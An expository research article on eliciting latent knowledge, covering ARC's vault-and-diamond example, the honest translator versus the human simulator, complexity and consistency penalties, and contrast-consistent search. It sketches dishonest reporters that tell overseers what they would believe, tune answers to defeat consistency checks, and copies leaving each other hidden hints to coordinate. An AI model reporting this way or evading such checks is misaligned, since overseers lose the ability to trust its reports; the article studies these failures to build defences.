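# Consistency, downstream-dependence and intervention penalties for training honest reporters

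## Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to tell people facts that it uses in its own computation but that do not show in its output. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named the problem and gave it its standard form. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced that report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The difficulty shows up in training, where a system that reports what it has computed can give the same answers as one that reports what people would believe, on every question people are able to check.

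### The vault, the diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues use the running example of a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to use the devices to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge some of the forecast videos, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then picks the action sequence whose video the second model predicts they will rate highest.

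Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. The search may well pick one that swaps the diamond for a fake or shows the camera a false picture, and the forecast video will look perfect. More cameras help, but the authors do not want to rely on them, because a clever enough plan might fool them all and the owner would be adding sensors to guard against the security system itself.

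Yet the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, because it correctly forecast what the camera would show after the camera stopped showing the room. Facts like this, which the predictor uses to make a forecast but which do not appear in it, are its latent knowledge. ARC has no formal definition of "knowledge" and instead uses cases that nobody would dispute, such as when the predictor forecasts a sparkling diamond *because* its internal state represents a convincing replica on the pedestal.

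If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest answer, they could reject the bad plan without understanding how the tampering worked. So ARC adds a reporter, a second output branch that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human language. People can train it only on cases where they know the right answers, and these cases are called the training distribution. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault and label the results, since its attempts at tampering would be crude and obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly on these cases will still answer honestly when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

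Researchers now build systems quite close to this. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations (the numbers inside a network as it processes text) and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the other model had learned to play Taboo, steering the user towards a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named both the word and the aim of the game. The researchers could check this answer because they already knew the word, whereas ELK is about cases where nobody can check.

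### How each reporter computes its answer

To say exactly what could go wrong, ARC assumes a simple predictor that does inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it, and together these distributions determine the probability of every combination of values. Some variables may be low-level, such as the voltage on a wire, and others high-level, such as whether a diamond is in the room. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes the probabilities of the rest given those values, and reads off the second part of the video.

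In this simplified world, people also have a Bayes net, but its variables are different. A person who labels a case watches both parts of the video, looks at the actions, infers the likely values of the variables in their own net, and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

Write *z* for everything the predictor has inferred, *v(z)* for the video contained in it, and *a* for the actions. Let *H* stand for human inference, which turns a video and some actions into values for the human's variables, and let *q* read the answer to the question off those values. Then two quite different reporters are possible:

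direct translator: answer = *q*(*T*(*z*))

human simulator: answer = *q*(*H*(*v*(*z*), *a*))

The direct translator applies a translation *T*, which computes each human variable from the corresponding predictor variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". *T* then loops over the points, finds the diamond, and picks the human value that covers its location. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's state and runs the human's inference on them.

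Suppose a thief carries off the diamond behind a screen that shows it still in place. The predictor's state represents the diamond as being in the thief's pack, so the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe because the video shows it on the pedestal. If the search procedure relies on the human simulator's answers, it is again rewarded for finding plans that fool people.

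This disagreement does not arise on the training distribution. People produced the labels by running *H*, that is, by watching videos and drawing conclusions, so the human simulator matches the labels by construction. The direct translator matches them wherever both the people and the predictor were right. If that holds in every training case, both reporters achieve a perfect loss, and the answers do not steer gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss) toward one over the other.

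The same ambiguity arises in less artificial cases than the vault. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learns to say whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer, which is where one would want the model's help. They call the dishonest version, which predicts what the engineer would say, an "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator it imitates need not be a person.

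Errors in the human labels make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator does not. ARC mostly sets this aside. It thinks there are workable ways to reduce errors, such as penalising an answer only when people are confident that it is wrong, and it points out that even with perfect labels, training could still produce either reporter.

### Why better labels do not settle it

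The obvious fix is to find training cases where the truth differs from the human's impression, and label them with the truth. ARC considers having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then write down what really happened. An observer might overlook the software flaw that the operator exploited, so a reporter that simulates the observer would get some answers wrong. But a person could understand the operator's trick, so a reporter that does the best possible inference in the human's Bayes net, checking every flaw a person could have thought of, also reproduces the operator's labels. It fails later, when the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect in transistors that no human knows about.

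The authors then give people AI assistants that do science for them, which again extends what people can check but still leaves a limit. Assisted science is not guaranteed to uncover everything gradient descent has put into the predictor, at least not with a comparable amount of computing. A reporter that simulates the best-informed humans available would pass every check those humans can make.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in present-day systems. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona in a language model to reveal what the model would otherwise hide. It warns that if a reviewer who saw only the model's output could have written the training data, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to simulate that reviewer. Its remedy is to let the labelling model see hidden instructions that an outside reviewer would not have. This works because the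 researchers planted the hidden fact themselves, so the remedy resembles the trusted operator in the vault.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the direct translator and the human simulator. Its method adds to each training example a description of how reliable the evaluator is, then describes an ideal evaluator to the model at deployment. In a test on one-digit addition, with rewards that partly favoured agreeing with the user, the share of wrong sums that the model endorsed fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, though three of the nine training runs showed no real benefit. The method therefore helped against a known bias in the feedback, but it is less clear whether it would help in the vault example, since a model could respond to the new description by simulating a stricter judge who watches the same misleading video.

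### One plausible failure is enough

The back-and-forth over labels is an instance of ARC's general method, which ARC describes as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, the builder says which reporter should come out of training in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that could come out instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story is inconsistent or impossible. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

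A counterexample is a described situation of this sort, together with its bad reporter. It counts against a strategy only if it is blatant. The model must understand the question, give an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, and "know" better, typically because it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

A counterexample has to be plausible, but it does not have to be likely. Christiano defended this standard in an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, where a single plausible story of failure is enough to rule out an algorithm. He argued that a method that depends on how today's networks happen to behave may break as they become more capable, perhaps with little warning, and that thinking of a failure story takes far less time than running an experiment. He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible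 failure story at 25 to 50%.

The natural objection is that the counterexamples involve networks nobody will ever train, ones that simulate physics at a low level or do tidy inference in a Bayes net. Christiano agrees that real networks will be messier, but he expects capable ones to contain steps much like Bayesian updating. He also doubts that a method which fails on simple reasoning will succeed on complicated reasoning, since he knows of no method that works because the reasoning is messy. This seems right as a way to choose what to work on, but a counterexample shows that a strategy can fail without showing how often it would. ARC treats its own counterexamples that way. If it had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, it would train many reporters with different combinations of the penalties it had rejected, and distrust any plan that even one of those reporters flagged.

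The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also invited outsiders to submit proposals for prizes. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that a breaker would need a new one to defeat it. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

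### Adding a penalty to the loss

If right answers can't separate the two reporters, something other than the answers has to. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training strategy that depends only on a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest one. ARC's proposal was to look at the reporter's parameters and at the computation it performs, and to train it on a sum:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

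The answer loss is zero for a good answer and positive for a bad one. The penalty, also called a regularizer, measures some structural feature of the reporter, and λ is a positive number that sets its weight (0.1 in ARC's sample code). When both reporters have an answer loss of zero, λ drops out of the comparison and the one with the lower penalty wins, by however small a margin. With a few wrong labels in the data the translator pays something extra in answer loss, and it still wins as long as

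λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty) > translator's extra answer loss.

So a penalty that favoured honesty would also let training tolerate some human error. But it is hard to find a penalty for which the bracketed term is reliably positive.

Penalising complexity looks like a good way to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain the whole human model, with all its concepts and the relations among them, while the translator only needs to specify how each concept appears in the predictor's variables. One could penalise large weights, and increase the difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question. The translator would then need only a handful of concepts, while the simulator would still need nearly the whole human model.

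ARC's counterexample is a bigger predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the human's model, which stays the same size whatever the predictor looks like. The translator's complexity depends on the distance between the two models. Suppose a reporter has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the translation is fairly short. If it works with molecules, atoms or fields, the translation needs more and more layers to get to "person", and eventually becomes longer than a description of the human model. The bracket then turns negative, and the penalty selects the simulator. ARC concedes that the physics here is not very realistic and that this could not go on forever, because the world is finitely complex, but argues more generally that there is no obvious limit on the translator's complexity.

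Penalizing computing time has much the same problem. Simulating a person requires inference across the human's whole net to answer even one simple question, but translation may not be the quick lookup it sounds like. In a predictor with ten trillion variables, almost any question may require the translator to consult a great many of them, and these small computations add up.

Christiano and colleagues work through both arguments in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor has learned these rules and holds a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain what they see with a short list of objects,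 such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. When asked whether such an object is at some place at some time, the translator looks up the object's exact cell pattern and adds up the probability of every history that has the pattern there. The simulator extracts the counts and works out which objects a person would infer from them. As the objects get larger, the translator's length and running time both grow in proportion to the number of cells, because it must store and check each pattern cell by cell. The rules by which people expect objects to move and collide grow more slowly, and so does the work of human inference, assuming that people's observations become coarser as the objects get bigger. For large enough objects, the simulator is therefore both simpler and faster. These growth rates are assumed, not proved, but they are consistent, which is enough under ARC's rules.

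The case against penalising computing time is still the weaker one, as ARC acknowledges. The simulator's computing time stays fixed only if the inference it has to do is easy. Inference can be extremely hard in general, and the translator has an advantage that might grow with the predictor, because it can reuse inference the predictor has already done. This matters only if the training questions require hard inference from the simulator that the translator can avoid. An encrypted message wouldn't work, for instance, because neither reporter could decrypt it. ARC left open whether someone could construct a suitable set of questions, but suggested that checking a reporter's answers against each other across many situations might create the extra work. One family of more elaborate proposals penalises inconsistent answers. A second penalises a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor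 computes late, and a third judges it by the answers it gives after someone has edited the predictor's internal state.

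## Penalising answers that do not fit together across different situations

A person who sees one answer at a time can only check whether it fits the video, and the human simulator's answers always do. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose comparing answers across situations. During training, they would run the predictor on many different inputs, question the reporter about each, and penalise patterns in the answers that a person finds implausible.

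The simplest check uses a pair of situations with nearly identical actions and footage, where tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only in the obvious case, because it answers according to what a person could detect. Someone comparing the two answers may find it odd that such a small change in the plan prevented the tampering.

However, such pairs may not exist. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center asked entrants to allow for undetectable tampering that a person could not recognise as similar to any detectable kind. The more ambitious check therefore uses statistics over many situations.

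Pres, Li and colleagues make a similar case about training language models in *Position* (2026). They argue that developers specify and evaluate a model's behaviour one output at a time, and that many failures are hard or impossible to detect without comparing responses to different inputs. For ELK, though, it is not enough for the answers to agree, because answers that describe what people believe may also agree with each other. The penalty has to target a pattern that human inference produces and honest translation does not.

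### Computing the penalty

ARC's algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a quantity, described in ordinary language, and list all its possible values.
2. Take the first part of a video and a sequence of actions from a dataset, run the predictor on them, and sample one of the internal states *z* that it considers possible.
3. Ask the reporter which of the listed values best describes the quantity in *z*, and record the answer.
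4. Repeat the second and third steps many times and turn the counts into proportions.
5. Show a person the quantity and the proportions. The person returns a score for how implausible it would be for the predictor and a direct translator to produce them.

If *R*(*z*) is the reporter's answer in state *z*, then over *n* samples

p(value) = (number of samples where *R*(*z*) = value) / *n*

penalty = implausibility of p, as the person judges it.

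The person only has to judge whether the overall distribution makes sense. They don't need to know what happened in any single sample, so the method can use forecasts that nobody could label.

ARC suggests searching for quantities on which the reporter is likely to do badly, because choosing them at random would waste most of the checks. Most of the useful expectations are also conditional. For example, people expect objects to stay put, so they think a block is probably in a certain place if it was there a moment ago. One can test this by asking for the block's position at both times and looking only at the samples where it started in that place. If the condition is rare, one needs a better way to find samples that satisfy it.

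A person's beliefs may be less precise than a single probability. They may only believe that one event makes another more likely, or that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Their expectations will also contain mistakes, and a check loose enough to allow every mistake would rule nothing out. Christiano and colleagues had no general way to define consistency and were not sure that it should be about probabilities. They postponed the question because they did not think it was the main obstacle. They would not have known how to build a working method even from a simple check that the honest reporter passed exactly.

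### Two explanations for a diamond that looks safe

Their worked example has a robber who will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. (These rates would be far too high for random actions, but the argument does not depend on that.)

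Now let X be some innocuous-looking property of the actions, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. This can corrupt neighbouring locations, and it is the first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor understands the mechanism and puts the probability of tampering given X at 49%. A person can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but does not see why it matters and still expects tampering 1% of the time. Both put the chance of a successful defence at 1%. Suppose also that tampering and successful defence are independent, and that the diamond looks safe whenever at least one of them happens. Then, given X,

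predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe = 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.5%

person's probability that the diamond looks safe = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%.

The direct translator passes on the predictor's view. It reports tampering in 49% of the samples, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49%. The two probabilities can be multiplied because the vault is equally likely to have stopped the robber whether or not there was tampering.

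The human simulator works from the same forecast videos, so the diamond looks safe in 49.5% of its samples too, and in each of these it works out what a person would conclude. By Bayes' rule, a person who sees a safe-looking diamond after X would believe

P(tampering) = 0.01 / 0.0199 = 50.3%

P(diamond safe) = 0.01 / 0.0199 = 50.3%

P(both) = 0.0001 / 0.0199 = 0.50%.

When the video shows the diamond gone, the person concludes that neither happened. Multiplying each of these figures by 49.5% gives tampering in 24.9% of all samples, a safe diamond in 24.9%, and both in 0.25%. This assumes that the simulator chooses answers at random, in proportion to the person's probabilities.

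| Reporter's answer, given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering only | 48.5% | 24.6% |
| Diamond safe, no tampering | 0.5% | 24.6% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 50.5% | 50.5% |

If the simulator's two events were independent, "both" would occur in 0.249 × 0.249 = 6.2% of samples, 25 times the actual rate. The simulator reports a safe diamond in 1% of the samples where it reports tampering and in 33% of the rest. The correlation coefficient is about −0.32, compared with zero for the translator.

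This happens because either event is enough to explain the picture, so a person who has accepted one has no reason to suppose the other as well. If safe-looking diamonds turned up as rarely as the person expected, the effect would balance out over all the cases, but here they turn up 25 times as often.

Christiano and colleagues mistakenly give the simulator's probability of "both" as 0.5%. The method in their footnote, which multiplies the probability the person would assign after seeing a safe-looking video by the predictor's probability of such a video, gives 0.25%. The 0.5% figure is the share of "both" among samples that look safe. By coincidence, it is also very close to the translator's figure, which they state correctly. The mistake does not affect the argument, because 0.25% is even further below 6%.

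The calculation also works in general. Let *t* and *s* be the person's probabilities for tampering and for a safe diamond, *h* the person's probability that the diamond looks safe, and *m* the predictor's. Then, in the simulator's answers,

P(both) − P(tampering) × P(safe) = (*m* *t* *s* / *h*) × (1 − *m* / *h*).

This is negative when *m* is greater than *h*, as in the example. It is positive when people expect safe-looking diamonds more often than they occur, and zero when the two probabilities match. So the penalty cannot always target negative correlations. One has to ask the reporter about four things at once (X, tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe), which gives 16 combinations of answers. Their frequencies show whether people over- or underestimate *m*, and the penalty then applies to whichever sign of correlation the simulator should produce.

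In another footnote ARC concedes that tampering and defence might not be independent in reality, perhaps because the vault has the resources for only one of them, but says that the simulator's negative correlation is still larger than the translator's whenever *m* exceeds *h*. This claim is too strong, because the formula ignores how the predictor relates the two events. The simulator's answers stay the same however strongly the events exclude each other in reality. Suppose X leads to tampering in 25% of cases, to a successful defence in another 25%, and never to both. The diamond looks safe half the time, so the simulator still answers roughly 25% for tampering, 25% for defence and 0.25% for both. The translator answers 25%, 25% and 0%, which is slightly more anticorrelated, so it receives the higher penalty.

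A case like this should be unusual. At the original rates of 49% and 1%, even a vault that can never do both gives the translator a correlation of only about −0.1. Real dependencies should also produce positive correlations for some choices of X and negative ones for others, so they should roughly cancel over many choices, while the simulator's correlation has a predictable sign each time. The check therefore gives the translator an advantage on average, but not for every X, and someone in the environment could deliberately arrange the exceptions.

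### Why the simulator cannot easily adapt

The simulator fails this check because it treats each input separately. To pass, it would have to account for its answers on other inputs. If training chooses those inputs at random, the reporter cannot predict which ones matter, and there are exponentially many possible combinations. ARC hoped that honest answers might then take the least computation, which would provide the hard problems that a penalty on computing time needs.

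Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers a parallel in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply at every stage using a polynomial amount of memory, so it cannot establish any claim beyond what that much memory could verify. If there are two provers who cannot communicate, each has to give answers consistent with the other's without knowing what the other was asked, and in general they cannot work out how to do this even in exponential time. The verifier can therefore use them to check a much broader class of claims. A consistency check resembles the two-prover case because the same reporter answers each sample in isolation.

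The Alignment Research Center told contest entrants that consistency checks were one way to make the loss reliably hard to game, probably with the AI helping to compute the loss. It considered this the most plausible way for a method to succeed without looking inside the model.

### A reporter that cancels the correlations

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest set of answers will always pass the consistency checks. If none did, the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth, but choosing between two consistent stories usually also requires some prior preference, such as one for simple models that have worked before. For the correlation check, they sketch a dishonest reporter that would pass.

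The reporter begins as a human simulator and works out how likely a person would find each state of affairs. It then looks for properties X, Y and Z such that X holds in the present case and simulating a person would make Y and Z strongly correlated given X. It finds the sign of that correlation and shifts its own probabilities in the opposite direction, without changing what they imply about the video. It repeats this for enough sets of properties that the reduction in the penalty outweighs what it loses by departing from the person's answers.

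In the vault, Y is tampering and Z is a safe diamond. The diamond looks safe in 49.5% of samples, and the reporter cannot change that, but it can change how it explains them. It could report tampering in 28.9% of all samples, a safe diamond in 28.9%, and both in 8.4%. The two reports would then no longer be correlated, since 0.289 × 0.289 is about 0.084, and 28.9 + 28.9 − 8.4 still comes to about 49.5. But the diamond is really safe in only 1% of cases, so this reporter calls it safe about 29 times as often as it should. A person who knows only that X somehow makes the diamond look safe has no obvious reason to prefer the true figures.

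Such a reporter could even appear more consistent than the translator by pushing the correlation past zero, in the opposite direction from the one that would expose a simulator. Ideally the translator would have the lowest possible penalty, but this is hard to arrange when people's expectations contain systematic errors. ARC said it had very little idea whether this problem was fatal to consistency penalties in general.

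### Doing without the predictor

The dishonest reporter still seems to need a lot of computation. To shift the correlation in the right direction, it has to know whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe after X. It cannot learn this from the predictor's state in the present case, so it would apparently have to run the predictor again on several other inputs with X. These extra runs take more computation as the predictor grows, while the rest of the reporter's work happens in the human's model and takes the same amount whatever the predictor's size. The translator does not need the extra runs, because it reads off a result that the predictor has already computed.

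ARC proposes giving the reporter an intermediate model. Suppose the human's model has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² *N*. The intermediate model captures somewhat more than people understand, and when it disagrees with them, they are probably wrong. The reporter can therefore use it to guess the sign of the correlation without using the predictor. If compute is proportional to model size, a billion runs of the intermediate model take 2 × 10⁹ *N* units of compute, one five-hundredth of what it takes to go through the predictor's variables once. The translator's work grows with the predictor, so the translator is slower than this reporter once the predictor is large enough.

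An obvious objection is that a model of size 2*N* will miss most of what a model of size 10¹² *N* has learned. The smaller model may capture how repeated memory access corrupts a camera but not some stranger trick that only the predictor has learned. On checks that involve the stranger trick, the reporter would leave the correlation in place and incur the penalty, while the translator would not.

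The dishonest reporter does not have to pass every check, though. It only needs a lower total penalty than the translator, and it has saved a great deal of computing time. It also does not need precise estimates. In the example, suppose the intermediate model estimates the chance of a safe-looking diamond at 40%, while the predictor estimates it at 49.5%. If the reporter tunes its answers to the 40% estimate, the remaining correlation is about −0.07, compared with −0.32 before. The largest discrepancies between people and the predictor produce the largest correlations, and a slightly better model may be quite likely to detect those discrepancies.

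Much therefore depends on how many of people's important errors a slightly larger model can find. The number would vary between predictors, but under ARC's rules one plausible predictor is enough for a counterexample. One response is to give consistency absolute priority over speed, so that no saving in time could make up for a failed check. Training would then favour whichever reporter scored best on consistency, which might be the one that overcorrects.

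ARC called its general argument far from watertight and thought it quite possible that some other consistency check would give translation a large computational advantage. It also described the dishonest reporter as a rough sketch. To reject a specific proposal, one would want to write out both the checks and the reporter in full and confirm that the reporter gets a low loss.

Penalties that only partly work might still be useful. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that improved penalties could force reporters to combine real translation with a few dishonest shortcuts, because that would be the easiest way to pass the checks. They would then try imitative generalisation, which searches for information that helps a person do a task instead of training a network to do the task directly. A person would use a learned translation and a learned set of shortcuts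 to score as well as they could on the penalised training task, and then answer questions with the translation alone. The learned information would have to be in a form people can use, which may be less efficient than building it straight into a network.

### Copies that leave each other messages

The comparison with isolated provers assumes that the reporter's answers on different inputs are isolated from each other. Noumero, an online commenter, objected that a sufficiently capable AI might realise it was being compared with other copies of itself and leave hints for them in its environment, so that the copies could coordinate their answers. Noumero thought a worst-case analysis had to assume this would be possible however well the developers isolated the system.

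Christiano replied that this was an important family of counterexamples that ARC's report had not really addressed. He connected it with learned optimizers, which are networks that training has shaped to search for ways of achieving some goal, and offered several partial responses. Training could reward a reporter for assigning high probability to the answers that agree with the other copies' answers, instead of for its score in the consistency game. If the system was searching for ways out of its isolation, one could try to elicit knowledge earlier, from the part that evaluated those ways. If it was not searching, only gradient descent would push towards coordination, and he considered gradient descent a fairly weak adversary.

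Christiano also mentioned homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting it. If it increased the computation required by only about 1,000%, developers could perhaps encrypt every training example for the reporter, which might defeat any adversary, though he would not have bet on it without much more thought. He agreed that in the worst case the objection applied to every proposal in the report. ARC set it aside to work on the simpler problem first, and contest entrants did not have to solve it, so it remains open. Christiano described ARC's choice as an aesthetic judgement about which difficulties to tackle first.

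### Using consistency to shorten the honest reporter

Requiring consistency could also make an honest reporter simpler to specify. A complexity penalty fails when the translation takes longer to write down than the human's model does. But if requiring answers to fit together determines part of the translation, the reporter does not have to contain that part explicitly.

Christiano had tried a version of this earlier in 2021, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. There the dishonest model looks up what a person would say in the same world model that the honest one uses. In his example, the world model takes *N* = one trillion bits to specify. An output branch that answers honestly takes 10,000 more, and one that predicts human answers takes only 1,000 more. A preference for simplicity therefore selects the dishonest model, at *N* + 1,000 bits against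 *N* + 10,000.

His remedy is to give one network both branches and to specify it in two stages. The first stage fixes the branches and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second fills in the other half, on the condition that the two branches agree on the training questions. Most ways of filling it in would produce imaginary people who use language wrongly, so the branches would disagree. If only one way in 2^10,000 produces agreement, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

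(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000.

The honest branch now offsets its own complexity, but this only brings it level with the dishonest model. To break the tie, Christiano would add examples where a more careful labelling process corrects people's simple mistakes, so that a model of the simple process no longer fits the data. A model could still imitate the careful process, but he supposed that this would take 2,000 bits. He described the full set of his assumptions as somewhat heroic.

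*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after joint work with Christiano, describes many ways to attack the proposal. The network can impose any condition on the second stage using no more bits than it takes to state the condition, and a dishonest model can do this too. It might require the world model to be logically consistent, or require one half of each training input to predict the other. Such conditions save bits of their own. They may also determine much of how people use language, in which case agreement between the branches would save few additional bits, and the honest branch would take more bits to specify than it saves.

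The follow-up tries to fix this by requiring agreement on all possible inputs, except for questions that people could not be expected to understand. But a model of people who understand nothing satisfies this condition trivially. Because that model is so simple, the condition excludes very little and saves few bits. The author calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the fix.

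In the later report, Christiano and colleagues first used consistency to compress the predictor. A translator depends on the predictor's details. It might detect a diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, and with almost any other predictor it would give gibberish. The human simulator only has to find the video and the actions, so it works with many more predictors. A penalty on reporters that work with many predictors would therefore favour translation. For example, if a 1,000-bit predictor is one of only eight that give sensible answers with a certain reporter, anyone who has the reporter needs just three more bits to identify the predictor, a saving of 997 bits.

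A dishonest reporter can get the same credit by memorising the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a few parts of the predictor against its stored copy. If anything differs, it answers nonsensically, and otherwise it simulates a person. The reporter needs to store little if the predictor has a short description, which is possible if it applies a few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms.

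When the predictor is that simple, however, the translation ought to be compressible. So ARC suggested training only part of the reporter to answer questions and filling in the rest to make it consistent. Suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. The reporter could specify a few facts about diamonds, for example that they are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, instead of spelling out which configurations of quarks are diamonds. A search would then find a classifier that fits those facts. They may be enough to single out diamonds, and everything else that people know about diamonds could be used to test whether the search had found the right thing. Such a reporter could be shorter than the human simulator, which has to contain everything people know about diamonds.

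The search might find the human simulator instead, because its answers also match what people believe about diamonds. The reporter would need a short description of a family of classifiers that excludes the simulator. Researchers could use training to search for this description instead of designing it by hand, but ARC did not know whether one exists.

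## Requiring a statement and its negation to add up: contrast-consistent search

ARC's consistency checks were only theoretical. A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the first consistency penalty that many researchers went on to study in real language models. CCS compares two answers to one question, rather than comparing different situations, and requires the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to one.

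CCS also uses no labels, so a human simulator gains nothing by reproducing human labels. Compared with ARC's total loss, it drops the answer loss and trains the reporter on penalties alone. Burns and colleagues hoped that a model's representation of truth would satisfy logical conditions that few other features satisfy, so that searching for a feature that meets those conditions would find it. They distinguished their work from ARC's worst-case problem and asked only how much progress they could make on current models.

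### From a pair of statements to a probability

The reporter in CCS is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether the activations contain some piece of information. Most probes learn from labelled examples. CCS instead uses contrast pairs, each made of two texts that answer the same question in opposite ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true, but researchers don't have to label which.

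Call the texts *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, and let φ(*x*) be the language model's activations when it reads *x*. The activations of the two texts differ in at least two ways, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the method subtracts the average μ⁺ of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and does the same for "No":

φ̃(*x*⁺) = φ(*x*⁺) − μ⁺

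φ̃(*x*⁻) = φ(*x*⁻) − μ⁻

This step is normalisation. (Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but the method does not depend on it.) The probe then computes

*p*(*x*) = σ(θ · φ̃(*x*) + *b*),

where θ is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text lies.

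Training adjusts θ and *b* to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss pushes at least one of the two probabilities towards zero. To answer a question, the method averages its two estimates of "yes",

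*p̃* = ½[*p*(*x*⁺) + (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))],

and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. However, nothing in the loss determines whether high values mean true or false. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both and kept whichever gave the higher accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the labels.

### The original results

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets covering review sentiment, text topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on the other five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted to split evenly between the two options, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt,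 with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for direct questioning.

A more relevant test for latent knowledge is whether the probe stays accurate when the model's own answers get worse. Burns and colleagues tested this by starting each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the other models mostly withstood the misleading prefix, so, as *My reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* objected, there was little loss of accuracy for CCS to avoid. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect on the models. The misleading prefix may therefore have made UnifiedQA less accurate because it was unfamiliar, without inducing the model to say things that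 it represented as false.

The probes carried over from one task to another. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. This makes it unlikely that CCS had merely found a quirk of each dataset, and suggests that the models had some general representation related to truth.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most, reached 70.1% accuracy when applied to the differences φ̃(*x*⁺) − φ̃(*x*⁻), almost as good as CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that truth is a prominent feature inside language models. The result could also mean that the method finds whatever is prominent, and that truth happened to be prominent in these datasets.

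### Any yes-or-no feature can have a perfect loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that minimizing the loss does not by itself favor probes that track truth. Their first theorem states that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, such as by whether they contain an even number of letters, some probe sorts them in exactly that way and has the lowest possible loss.

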